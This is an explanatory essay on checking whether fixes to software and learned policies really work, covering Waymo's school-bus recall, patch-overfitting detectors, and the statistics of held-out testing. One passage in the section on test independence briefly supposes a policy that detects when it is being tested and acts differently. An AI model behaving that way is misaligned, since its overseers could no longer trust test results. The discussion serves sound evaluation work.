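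Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts Waymo's explanation for another reason. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars in the videos don't visibly stop or even slow down, whereas Waymo describes cars that were stopping or had stopped and then set off again. The district's transportation director also said that some cars did not stop as they approached a bus. Cars that never began to yield wouldn't fit Waymo's account well, though some might have slowed in a way that is hard to see on a bus camera.

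Koopman also objects that a bus with its signals on stays stopped, so a car can't be in its way. This is a good criticism of the software's behavior but not of Waymo's explanation, since Waymo agrees that the cars were wrong to move.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The best-documented incident after the fix happened in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

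A school bus had stopped on a street with two through-lanes in each direction, its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by, and the worker answered "No." The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

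The November update was supposed to remove this symptom, but it could hardly have done so here. A rule that makes the car wait for active signals has no effect if a person tells the car that the signals are off. Similarly, no edit to the Seaquest program's rules could make up for the oxygen level missing from its inputs. Until the worker answered, the Waymo car did roughly what one would want from the patch. It stopped while other drivers didn't, and it waited for an answer.

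The incident therefore counts against Waymo's service as a whole, including its remote staff, but it is only weak evidence that the recalled fault remained. It does suggest that the car had trouble recognizing the bus's signals, since it would otherwise have had no reason to query the remote staff.

The Atlanta incident may have had another cause. Waymo said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* (O'Kane, 2025). That is plausible for the start of the maneuver, since the car approached from the right and the stop arm was on the left, but less so for the rest, when the car drove along the whole left side of the bus.

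| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Would the new priority rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| The car tries to get out of the bus's way | Waymo's recall filing | Yes, Waymo wrote it for this fault |
| A remote worker gives the wrong answer | NTSB's account of January 12 | No, the rule doesn't apply if the car takes the signals to be off |
| The car can't see the signals | Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta incident | No |
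| The car sees the signals but doesn't recognize them | The question on January 12; Waymo's collection of data on bus light patterns in Austin | No, though other changes in the release might |

A bus camera records the same thing in all four cases. If the November update eliminated only the cause in the top row, the other causes would still produce incidents. The district would reasonably say that the problem wasn't fixed, and Waymo could just as reasonably say that it had corrected the defect described in the recall. Engineers would need this distinction to choose the next patch, though the risk to children crossing the road would remain whichever description was used.

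Koopman suggests remedies that don't depend on finding the cause. Waymo could treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, keep its cars away from scheduled stops when buses are due, or put safety drivers in the cars during those hours. A car that waited for every stopped bus wouldn't need to recognize the signals or request help with them, although it might get stuck behind a parked one. Like the rule added to the Seaquest program, these patches are crude but fairly easy to review.

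### Why "most came after the fix" is not a failure rate

When NHTSA opened the query, it said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The update may still have greatly reduced the rate of violations, so this doesn't show that it made no difference or made things worse.

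The rate depends on how many stopped buses the cars met. Let n₁ be the number of incidents before the fix and E₁ the number of encounters with buses that had their signals on, and let n₂ and E₂ be the same quantities afterward. The fix coincided with a lower rate if

n₂/E₂ < n₁/E₁, or equivalently n₂/n₁ < E₂/E₁

NHTSA's statement means only that n₂ is larger than n₁. The period after the fix was much longer, so E₂ is probably larger than E₁ too. The first known event from the recalled fault was on September 22, eight weeks before Waymo finished installing the update. Nearly a year passed between the end of installation and the recall query, including about 35 weeks of school.

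Suppose the cars met 1,000 loading buses every school week and had 10 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 20 in the 35 weeks after it. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 1.25 to 0.57 per 1,000 encounters. If the cars had met twice as many buses per week after the fix, the rate would have fallen to 0.29.

The number of encounters per week could have risen or fallen. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. With 2,895 vehicles under review, that implies a total of about 3,900. The total is larger than the 3,067 vehicles in the recall, but the number under review is slightly smaller. The vehicles' routes and hours may also have changed. People were watching more closely after the Atlanta video, so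 they may have reported incidents that would have gone unnoticed before.

It is also hard to tell which incidents NHTSA counted. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the total in the regulator's filing is confidential and that the public part lists eight citations from Austin. Reuters gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The 19 match the district's count from November 2025, so they probably include none from after the fix.

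Austin counted 19 violations before the update was complete and five in the two months after, which suggests the opposite of NHTSA's statement. If NHTSA included all 19, at least 20 other incidents must have come after the fix, most of them from later months, other cities or Waymo's internal reports. If it included only some of the 19, the number after the fix could be smaller.

Even the drop in Austin isn't clear evidence of improvement. The 19 violations occurred over about 13 weeks, or about 1.5 per week. The next five occurred over about eight weeks, but schools were closed for perhaps three of those, so the rate was about one per school week. With so few incidents, the difference could easily be chance.

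The incidents in December and January still show that the patch did not completely fix the symptom, since a correct patch would have kept every car waiting at every bus that had its signals on. But the incident counts can't show how much the cars improved.

### Waymo's case for improvement

Waymo told Axios that it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In November 2026, it said it had made "significant improvements" and mentioned that there had been no citations since March.

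If that last claim is true, it is the best public evidence in Waymo's favor. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, so violations there are hard to miss. Roughly 19 weeks of school passed between the end of March and the opening of the query. At even one violation per week, we would expect about 19 in Austin alone, and seeing none by chance would be very unlikely.

However, the claim comes from Waymo, and Bot Mutiny could not verify it. Violations may also go uncited, especially in cities where the buses lack cameras. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on somebody catching a car in the act. A long stretch without citations could also mean that Waymo's cars were avoiding school buses, which would protect children but wouldn't show that the cars had learned to wait.

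If the November fix had solved the whole problem, the citations should have stopped then rather than in March. It seems more likely that the update was incomplete and that Waymo made other changes over the winter, to its software or its remote assistance. Programmers often need several attempts to fix ordinary bugs too. In that case, a record free of citations since March would be evidence that the later changes worked, but Waymo has said very little about them.

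### Comparisons with human drivers

Human drivers commit the great majority of the thousands of school bus violations in Austin, School Bus Fleet reports, and other drivers also passed the stopped bus that the Waymo car passed on January 12. But in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that Waymo's cars were "perhaps 10x worse" than people. He divides Austin's 24 Waymo violations by the roughly 200 Waymo cars in the city to get 12%, and compares this with a human rate that he puts at around 1% of drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis.

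This comparison has the same weakness as NHTSA's majority, because it counts vehicles rather than encounters with loading buses. A robotaxi may drive all morning and afternoon, while a private car may make one short trip or stay parked. If each Waymo car met about 12 times as many loading buses as the average private car, the two violation rates per encounter would be the same. The true ratio could be well below 12, in which case Koopman is right, but nobody has published it.

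Koopman also cites the district's finding that about 98% of people who received one violation in the first semester did not receive a second, and concludes that people are "more trainable" than the robotaxis. But if only about 1% of drivers get a violation in a semester, almost nobody would get two even if the first hadn't changed how they drove. Austin's yearly violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 to a little over 7,000 after it installed cameras, which is better evidence that people learned.

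Koopman's argument about Waymo's mileage is stronger. Waymo cites its record of far fewer injuries to pedestrians than human drivers cause, and its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Koopman replies that they drove most of those miles with other versions of the software, so the record is weak evidence of how the current version behaves around buses. Waymo's explanation of the fault supports him. The company says an August update to the predictions produced a behavior that earlier versions didn't have, and the good safety record of those versions did not reveal it.

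Koopman's count of the failed fixes is less persuasive. He lists the original software, the November fix and the December recall as three failures, but the recall covered the same update that Waymo had installed in November. Based on the filing, Waymo announced one patch twice. That patch still failed to fix a problem that Waymo had told the district was solved.

### What the regulator asked for

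Waymo has offered one figure for how often its cars encounter school buses: "thousands of school bus encounters weekly," according to Education Week (2026). This suggests that its cars usually behave properly, but one can't use it to calculate a violation rate for Austin because it isn't specific to that city. It may also include buses that were parked or driving normally.

A useful comparison would need:

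- the number of encounters with buses that had their signals on, for each version of the software and each city;
- the number of times a car passed the bus in those encounters, including cases without a citation;
- the cause of each failure, and whether a remote worker was involved.

Separating the causes would show whether the recalled fault had disappeared while others remained. It would also help to count the cases where a car waited correctly only because a remote worker told it to. The question of how many encounters would be enough applies to held-out testing in general.

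In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. It asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, when the car had requested remote help, and what rules governed whether a car could proceed. It also asked for every relevant test and its results, and for every relevant design change since March 2020. Waymo's answers were due by January 20, 2026. But NHTSA asked for each vehicle's total number of encounters up to that time, and comparing the periods before and after the fix would require a separate total for each period, including later encounters.

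Even if the regulator has good figures, the public may not see them. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA asked Waymo about a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the space for the number of complaints and reports is blank.

The filings also don't show how much of the faulty behavior was learned. Waymo describes a changed "method for predicting" what others will do, which could be a neural network, hand-written code or a mixture. Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles everything from the sensors to the driving. He expects such systems to do well in ordinary traffic but to be hard to correct in unusual cases. The incidents are consistent with that expectation, but a badly chosen priority in hand-written code could also have caused them.

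It is also unclear what kind of patch Waymo made. It could have added a rule, adjusted how the software weighs competing considerations, or retrained a network on more examples of buses. These would need different checks, since a reviewer can read a new rule but not a retrained network.

In its filing, Waymo described its testing before the release only as "successful validation," without specifying whether the tests used recorded drives, simulations or real buses, or whether any differed from the incidents that prompted the fix. Waymo's engineers could have replayed those incidents, seen the cars wait, and released the update without testing a bus whose signals the car failed to recognize.

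## Ways to find out whether a patch is wrong

To find out whether a patch is wrong beyond the incident that prompted it, engineers need to test it in new situations. A computer can generate thousands of these, but someone or something has to decide what the right behavior is in each one. Software researchers call this the test-oracle problem, and it limits all of their methods for exposing overfitting patches. Several of these methods are also better at finding what a patch broke than what it left unrepaired.

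### Looking for crashes

Some behavior is wrong in any program, so a tool can recognize it without knowing what the program is for. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, used this idea in a tool called Opad:

1. Opad takes inputs from a project's existing tests and alters them at random, favoring changes that make the program run new parts of its code. Programmers call this fuzz testing.
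2. It runs the unpatched and patched programs on each input.
3. It rejects the patch if the patched program crashes or mishandles memory on an input that caused the unpatched program no such trouble.

The comparison with the unpatched program matters because large programs have other bugs, which even a correct patch will leave in place.

Opad generated between 452 and 31,904 tests for each of 45 bugs and rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%) from GenProg and three other repair tools. However, 248 of the rejected patches were for a single libtiff bug. On the other bugs, Opad rejected 73 of 179 (41%). It misses any patch that makes a program give a wrong answer without crashing or misusing memory.

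Opad also rejected correct patches for three bugs. In one case, the faulty program exited early and never reached an outdated assertion. The correct patch let the program continue, and the assertion then stopped it.

These mistakes offset some of the benefit. The repair tool SPR, which stops at the first patch that passes, found correct patches for 11 bugs on its own. With only Opad's crash check added, it found them for 12, because the check removed 13 wrong patches that came before a correct one. When Yang and colleagues added the memory checks, the number fell to 10.

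When testing a policy, a collision or an empty oxygen tank could signal a fault, as a crash does when testing software. Such checks should catch failures of skill and some regressions, but they are poorly suited to goal errors. If a robot smoothly carries a parcel to the wrong room, someone who didn't know where the parcel should go would see nothing wrong.

### Making the old and new programs differ

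*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) presents DiffTGen, a tool that searches for inputs on which the unpatched and patched programs behave differently. Suppose a patch changes the condition `x < 999` to `x < 1000`. If x is a whole number, the two conditions disagree only when x is 999, so random tests would probably miss the change. DiffTGen inserts a marker that the program reaches only when the conditions disagree, and a test generator then looks for an input that reaches it.

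One of their examples is a Java routine that should return true for words like "yes" and "true", and false for other text. It crashed on "tru" because it looked for a fourth letter. A repair tool changed a condition so that the routine also applied to other three-letter text a check meant for words starting with "Y", which looks only at whether the last two letters are "es". The patched routine correctly returned false for "tru" and passed every test. DiffTGen then found that it returned true for "@es", for which the old program had correctly returned false.

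Xin and Reiss tried DiffTGen on 79 patches that were probably wrong, and it exposed 39 of them. It found a regression in 34 of the 39. They used the developers' fix to decide which output was right, but someone who needs a patch wouldn't have that fix. Without it, a person would have to judge each difference in output.

DiffTGen also ignores every input on which the two programs agree, even if both are wrong, so it can miss that a fix is incomplete. The exception patch for the parcel robot changes the policy's behavior only for red boxes with office labels, and it handles all of those correctly. Comparing the patched and unpatched policies would therefore reveal no fault, although the patched policy still sends white boxes with lab labels to the office. The same comparison would expose the color-blind patch, which mishandles two kinds of parcel that the old policy handled correctly.

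### Adding tests during repair

Generated tests could also guide the repair itself. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) tried this with jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg. jGenProg searched for two hours. When it found several patches that passed the original tests, the researchers chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. This changed the patch in 615 of 810 runs, but it never replaced a wrong patch with a correct one, and in some runs it replaced a correct patch with a wrong one.

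They had slightly more success with Nopol, which works out a new condition from the tests instead of trying random edits. Nopol had produced wrong patches for 39 bugs, and the extra tests led to a correct patch for one of them. In that bug, a condition accepted a product of zero or more when it should have accepted only a product greater than zero. Nopol's original patch added a requirement that the product be less than zero, so the condition could never hold. With the generated tests, it usually added "not equal to zero" instead, which is correct.

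The generated tests, like the test for the addition routine, took their expected answers from the faulty program, so some of them passed only if the fault remained. One correct patch failed an average of 1.1 generated tests, so requiring patches to pass every test would probably have eliminated it.

Recording a policy's actions before a patch and requiring the same actions afterward would have the same weakness. It would preserve the parcel robot's habit of going by color along with its ability to get through a crowded corridor.

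### Predicting correctness from the code

Learned classifiers predict whether a patch is correct from its code. *ComPass* first trains its classifier on 485,106 pieces of code and rewritten versions that do the same thing, so that it represents code more by what it does than by how it looks. The classifier is then trained on patches already labeled correct or overfitting. It classified 88% of 2,274 patches correctly, but its developers had added human fixes to balance the two classes. Its accuracy was 76% to 81% on software projects missing from its training data. One wrong patch it accepted added a check that could never run because an earlier line already handled the same case.

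In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on a more realistic mix of patches. The 819 patches, for 92 bugs, came from ten repair tools run under the same conditions, and only 129 were correct. They left one detector out of the main comparison because it crashed on about half of the patches. They didn't test ComPass or DiffTGen.

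They measured how many patches a developer would have to read before finding a correct one, and compared this with picking patches at random. If a bug has N patches and K are correct, the chance that n random picks include a correct one is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten patches, four of them correct, five picks give a 98% chance. Five is therefore the number that a detector has to beat for that bug if the developer wants to be at least 95% sure.

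The repair tools had produced at least one correct patch for 45 bugs. Picking a patch at random matched or beat each detector on 71% to 96% of these bugs. These figures include ties, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that random selection "outperforms" the detectors. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could have done better than a random pick. On the other 29, random picking still matched or beat each detector 55% to 93% of the time.

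The detectors made opposite mistakes. Invalidator, which analyzes how the program behaves when it runs, accepted 92% of the correct patches but also 65% of the wrong ones, and took about three minutes per patch. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, rejected 87% of the wrong patches but also more than half of the correct ones.

For someone checking a single patch rather than choosing among candidates, the share of approved patches that are correct matters more. In the comparison, 40% of the patches that LLM4PatchCorrect approved were correct, compared with about 16% of all the patches. Its approval is therefore evidence that a patch is correct, although an approved patch was still more likely to be wrong than right. On 170 patches from a repair tool based on a language model, no detector was clearly better than chance by a measure that counts both wrong patches approved and correct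 patches rejected.

A classifier for policy patches would need a similar collection of labeled examples, but the experiments on editing game-playing programs have produced only a few. Detectors that run the program are easier to adapt to policy patches.

Test results can also be wrong. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly, and *Decided or Open?* describes how to use these copies to check the results. The copies should pass, but one archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of another model's. People testing policies could do something similar by first running an agent known to behave correctly. If it fails, the test may be at fault.

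### A garden controller

An invented policy can show how these ideas work outside ordinary programs. Each morning, a controller decides whether to water a garden bed. It reads the temperature, the soil moisture and the level of a tank that only rain refills. Its owners want it to water whenever soil moisture is below 30%. During training, the soil was nearly always dry on hot days and moist on cool ones, and the controller learned this rule:

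```
if temperature > 25:   water
otherwise:             wait
```

Then comes a cool, dry week. The controller waits, and the plants wilt. An editor adds a line:

```
if temperature > 25:   water
elif moisture < 30:    water
otherwise:             wait
```

The added-line patch passes the revealing test but still waters on a hot day after rain, when the soil is already wet. A better version, the moisture patch, removes temperature altogether:

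```
if moisture < 30:      water
otherwise:             wait
```

### Finding where two policies part

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a way to compare two agents that would also suit a policy and its patched version. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses these steps:

1. Run policy A, and in each state check which action policy B would choose.
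2. When they disagree, save the state and run each policy separately from there for k steps.
3. Return control to A and continue until the next disagreement or the end of the episode.

A person can then watch the pairs of short runs and decide which policy behaved properly. *I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that summaries of such disagreements helped people identify the better of two agents. Checking a patch is harder, because the patched policy can be better overall and still be wrong in some of the states where it disagrees with the original.

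In the garden example, the old controller and the added-line patch disagree only on cool days with dry soil. The patched controller waters on those days, and the owners would approve every time. The comparison would never show them a hot day with wet soil, because both controllers water then. Like DiffTGen, it misses faults that the old and patched versions share.

Patches to agents built on language models are harder to check because the same agent can act differently each time it runs. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which describes a system for improving the software around such agents, includes instructions to compare the records from before and after a patch for every scenario whose result changed, to see whether the patch caused the change. This applies to new successes as well as new failures, since an agent may have passed by luck. Repeating each scenario several times with and without the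 patch would also help.

### Changing one cue at a time

The owners could find the remaining fault in the added-line patch by holding soil moisture at 60% and changing only the temperature. The controller waits at 20 degrees and waters at 30, but the intended goal depends on moisture alone, so the action shouldn't have changed. The moisture patch passes this test. The owners should also hold temperature fixed and change the moisture, because a controller that always waits would pass the first test.

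This method partly avoids the oracle problem, because the owners don't need to know the right action in either state, only that it should be the same in both. In software testing, a check on the relationship between two results is called a metamorphic test. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a tool that applies a related check to policies. The tool counts it as a bug if a policy succeeds in a hard situation but fails in an easier version of it. In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the easier version starts with the pole closer to upright. The tool found more than 100 such bugs in one policy.

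Some of these comparisons could expose a goal error as well as a lack of skill. In CoinRun, a coin slightly off the path near the start should be easier to get than one at the far end of the level. An agent that reaches the far coin but ignores the near one probably isn't pursuing coins.

However, the tester has to suspect the right cue. The parcel robot's color-blind patch goes by weight, so it would pass a test that changed only the color of each box. A changed action also isn't always a mistake. A good Pong player might use the opponent's position to aim, so a test that moved only the opponent could wrongly fail it. And two cues may matter only in combination, so changing one at a time could miss both.

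### Searching for failures

When nobody knows which cue to change, a program can search for scenarios in which the policy fails. It starts with a few scenarios, makes small random changes to them, keeps the ones that bring the policy closest to failure, and repeats. For the garden controller, a scenario could be a month of weather, and the search would change the timing of rain and heat until the plants died. *Gimitest* compares evolutionary and fuzz-based searches with random testing on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The two searches made the policy fire its left engine more often, while random tests made it favor the main engine, so the choice of search method affects which behavior is tested.

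The scenarios that made the old policy fail may not be the ones that make the patched policy fail. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most methods tailor their tests to one policy, and that it is unclear how useful those tests are for other policies. It proposes using several policies to choose difficult and varied tests from a larger pool. Someone patching a policy could use the old policy and a few alternative patches this way, but should also run a new search for failures on the final patch.

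The search still needs a way to recognize a failure. *Learning from the Test* (2026) uses a second agent, called a challenger, that learns from data collected while testing the first. If the challenger does better from the same starting state, the tested agent had room for improvement there. The challenger doesn't have to be better overall, so the comparison can reveal local faults even in a strong agent.

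This method is only as reliable as the reward used to judge which agent is better. In CoinRun, where the reward is right, a challenger that got more coins would expose the goal error, but in Seaquest a challenger might earn more points by shooting more sharks and saving fewer divers. *Learning from the Test* also treats a challenger's failure to win as empirical confirmation that the tested agent performs well. That conclusion seems too strong for a patch, because the challenger may have had no data about the situations where the patch is wrong.

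### Proving a property of a small policy

A short program made of if-statements allows a stronger check than testing. Each route through it corresponds to a set of conditions, so one can examine every route and cover every possible input. Suppose the owners want to prove that the controller waits whenever moisture is 30% or more. The added-line patch has three routes:

| Conditions | Action | Can moisture be 30% or more? |
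|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 25 | Water | Yes, so the property fails |
| Temperature at most 25, moisture below 30 | Water | No |
| Temperature at most 25, moisture at least 30 | Wait | Yes, and the action is right |

The top row gives a counterexample, such as a temperature of 30 and moisture of 60%. The moisture patch has only two routes, and the property holds for both. This proves the property, which no number of simulated mornings could do.

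The same approach would work for the Atari programs made with INTERPRETER. Their conditions compare single quantities, or differences between quantities, with thresholds, so each route through a program is a set of linear inequalities. Standard software can determine whether any values satisfy them all.

The proof covers only the property someone wrote down. The owners of the garden might prove that the controller waits on wet days and never think to ask about the tank. A proof about the action in each state also doesn't show what happens over a month. Proving that would require a model of the weather, the soil and the tank, and the conclusion would be only as reliable as the model. If the moisture sensor were faulty, the controller could satisfy the property and still drown the plants.

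### States that only the patched policy reaches

Both garden patches have a fault that none of these checks has found. Suppose the tank holds enough for ten waterings, and the bed dries out within a day. In the old records, there were never more than eight hot days between rains. The old controller watered only on hot days, so it never emptied the tank. Either patched controller will water every morning of a 15-day dry spell, so on the eleventh morning the tank will be empty and the pump will burn out.

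No recorded state has an empty tank, so comparing the policies on old records will not reveal this. Running the old controller and following each disagreement for three days won't reveal it either. The owners have to run the patched controller by itself, for long enough and in dry enough weather, to see what its own actions lead to.

| Check | Added-line patch | Moisture patch |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing test (cool day, dry soil) | Passes | Passes |
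| Comparison with the old controller on old records | No fault found | No fault found |
| Temperature changes, moisture stays at 60% | Fault found | No fault found |
| Proof that it waits when moisture is at least 30% | Fails | Succeeds |
| Simulated dry spell of 15 days | Pump burns out | Pump burns out |

In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) measured how misleading it can be to check a policy on the states another policy visited. They had automated editors revise a simulated hotel's pricing table to behave more like an approved pricing rule. One measure took the states the approved rule had visited and compared the mix of prices each edited table would choose there with the rule's own mix, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2. They also let each table set prices by itself in 5,000 new simulated episodes.

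| Policy | Distance from the approved rule, on that rule's states | Revenue per available room |
|---|---|---|
| Approved rule | 0 | 108.75 |
| Table edited by a language model | 1.197 | 108.47 |
| Table edited by tree search | 0.328 | 98.91 |

The table that looked more faithful earned about 9% less than the approved rule, while the one that looked much less faithful earned nearly as much as the rule. The mismatch may come partly from the measure of faithfulness, which compares the mix of prices within 12 broad groups of states rather than the price in each state. Prices also affect how many rooms remain for later customers, so an edited table soon leads to different situations than the approved rule does.

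The obvious remedy is to run the patched policy by itself, but a failure in that run does not always mean the patch is wrong. Opad rejected the correct libtiff patch because of a real fault that the patch had uncovered but not caused. The empty tank is a similar case. Going back to the temperature rule would save the pump but let the plants wilt again, so it is better to keep the moisture rule and add one that stops the pump from running when the tank is empty. The added rule would be another patch, and the owners would have to check it in the same way.

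## Which held-out tests are needed, and how many

A patch can need as few as five held-out tests or as many as several thousand. The number depends mostly on whether the team can set up the situation it is worried about or has to wait for it to occur by chance. It also depends on what the team wants to know, since a patch can work in one respect and fail in another.

### Four questions about one patch

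- Does the patch hold in variants of the situation that revealed the fault?
- Does it hold in different situations where the intended and mistaken goals call for different actions?
- Does the policy still do what it did properly before, in ordinary use?
- Does it cope with states that it reaches only because of the patch?

A good answer to one of these is weak evidence about the others. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, which evaluates machine-written tests on 619 coding tasks. In the best setup, the tests reproduced the fault on 59.29% of tasks, failing on the old code and passing on the developers' fix. The tests both reproduced the fault and correctly judged every patch in a sample of other patches on only 9.21% of tasks. The second standard is strict, but the gap is still very large.

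The parcel robot can illustrate possible tests for the four questions. Suppose it works day and night and has learned to set heavy boxes on a low bench in the lab, but the office has a high shelf. In addition to the three original patches, consider a daytime patch. It makes the robot follow labels by day, but its author overlooked a separate branch of the program that still uses color at night.

| Question | Test | Exception patch | Color-blind patch | Daytime patch | Label patch |
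|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of the revealing situation | Red, light box for the office, at night | right | right | wrong | right |
| Another conflict between label and color | White, light box for the lab, by day | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Ordinary use | A normal week of parcels | right | right | right | right |
| Ordinary use, rare case | Red, light box for the lab, by day | right | wrong | right | right |
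| State reached only after the patch | Red, heavy box for the office, by day | drops it | wrong room | drops it | drops it |

Testing on the normal week is easiest to arrange but least informative, since every patch passes. To find what the color-blind patch broke, the team has to include unusual parcels that the old policy happened to get right.

Even the label patch fails the last test. The old robot took every red box to the lab, so it never had to lift a heavy red one onto the office shelf. Like the garden controller's empty tank, this is a separate fault that the patch uncovered, so the team should keep the patch and teach the robot to use the shelf. Such tests are the hardest to write in advance, which is another reason to let the patched robot run by itself.

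### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a policy fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect.

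| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A policy that has passed ten tests might never fail, but ten tests can't rule out a failure rate of 25%.

To show a failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 tests if none fail and 473 if one does. It has to choose between these plans before testing. If it runs 299 tests and extends the run to 473 only when it sees a single failure, it gets two chances to pass, and the risk of approving a policy that fails 1% of the time rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

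The same arithmetic applies to rerunning the revealing test when the fault shows up only sometimes. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of a bug that makes 10% of runs fail. It takes 44 clean runs to be 99% confident that a fix has improved matters. A programmer who sees one rerun pass has learned almost nothing, because the test would have passed nine times out of ten without a fix. Even 44 clean runs show only that the failure rate is now below 10%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes 459 clean runs.

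### Placing tests in rare situations

Suppose a critical situation occurs in 0.1% of episodes, and the patched policy fails half the time when it does. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, so a team sampling episodes at random needs about 5,990 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the team can create the situation, five tests are enough, because they give a chance of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

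Placed tests can also support a claim about overall use if the team knows how often the situation arises. If the policy passes all 59 tests of the situation, its failure rate there is probably below 5%. The situation makes up 0.1% of episodes, so these failures should affect at most 0.005% of all episodes. Showing this by random sampling would take about 60,000 episodes without a failure.

This calculation has two weak points. It assumes the 59 tests are typical of the situation, which 59 deliveries of the same red box would not be. It also needs an estimate of how often the situation occurs, which placed tests can't provide. Waymo's four-hour session with borrowed school buses, for example, couldn't show how often its cars meet such buses on the road.

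### When the tests are not independent or representative

The formula assumes the tests are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure on the next. Suppose the parcel robot makes 300 clean deliveries over ten nights. If lamp glare sometimes makes labels unreadable, and lasts all night when it occurs, these deliveries are closer to ten tests than to 300. The upper bound on the share of bad nights is then 26%, and the team can't claim a failure rate below 1%.

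Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collect several reasons why failures cluster. A sequence of inputs may enter a region where the software fails and stay there for a while. A first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make another more likely. A driverless car may meet a sudden change in conditions and make a series of mistakes. They find that assuming test results are independent can make a reliability claim too optimistic, though it doesn't always.

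The usual remedy is to count larger units. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, treats a whole run as one observation, because each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends counting objects for any claim about objects new to the robot. By its calculation, estimating the success rate to within ten percentage points takes 93 different objects, and repeating trials with a few objects cannot make up for having fewer.

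The tests also have to be representative of use. Salako and Zhao call the pattern in which demands on a system arise in use its operational profile, and the bound holds only for the profile the tests came from. The profile can change when the building starts using new boxes, and a patch can also change it by leading the policy into new states. The calculation also assumes that the policy behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the policy can detect a test and act differently, running more tests won't help.

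### Counting regressions

A team can look for regressions by running the old and patched policies on the same scenarios. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) compares a robot policy with and without an added correction, starting each pair of runs from the same scene. Only pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails affect the comparison.

Small samples reveal only large differences. With ten trials of a task and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots. With a hundred trials, it is about 10 points. Pairing helps, but detecting a 20-point difference still takes 57 matched pairs, by the calculation in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, which assumes that the two policies get different results in 30% of pairs. A test of that size would very likely not detect that a patch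 had broken one delivery in 50.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) gives a policy final approval only if tests on fresh scenarios show that its success rate is at most five percentage points below a reference policy's, after allowing for chance and the number of policies compared. A team could reasonably set a similar limit for a patch.

The net difference can hide regressions. The color-blind patch corrected the policy's handling of two kinds of parcel and broke its handling of two others, so if all eight kinds were equally common, the net difference would be zero. Counting regressions separately avoids this problem. If the team randomly samples 299 cases that the old policy handled correctly, and the patched policy also gets them all right, the patch probably broke fewer than 1% of such cases.

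A team that reports a separate bound for each of the four questions has four chances to be wrong. To be 95% confident that all four bounds hold, it needs 437 clean tests per question for a bound of 1%, instead of the 299 needed for a single bound.

### Starting again after a failure

When a test fails and the fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to throw out the earlier results and start counting from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) discuss this 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

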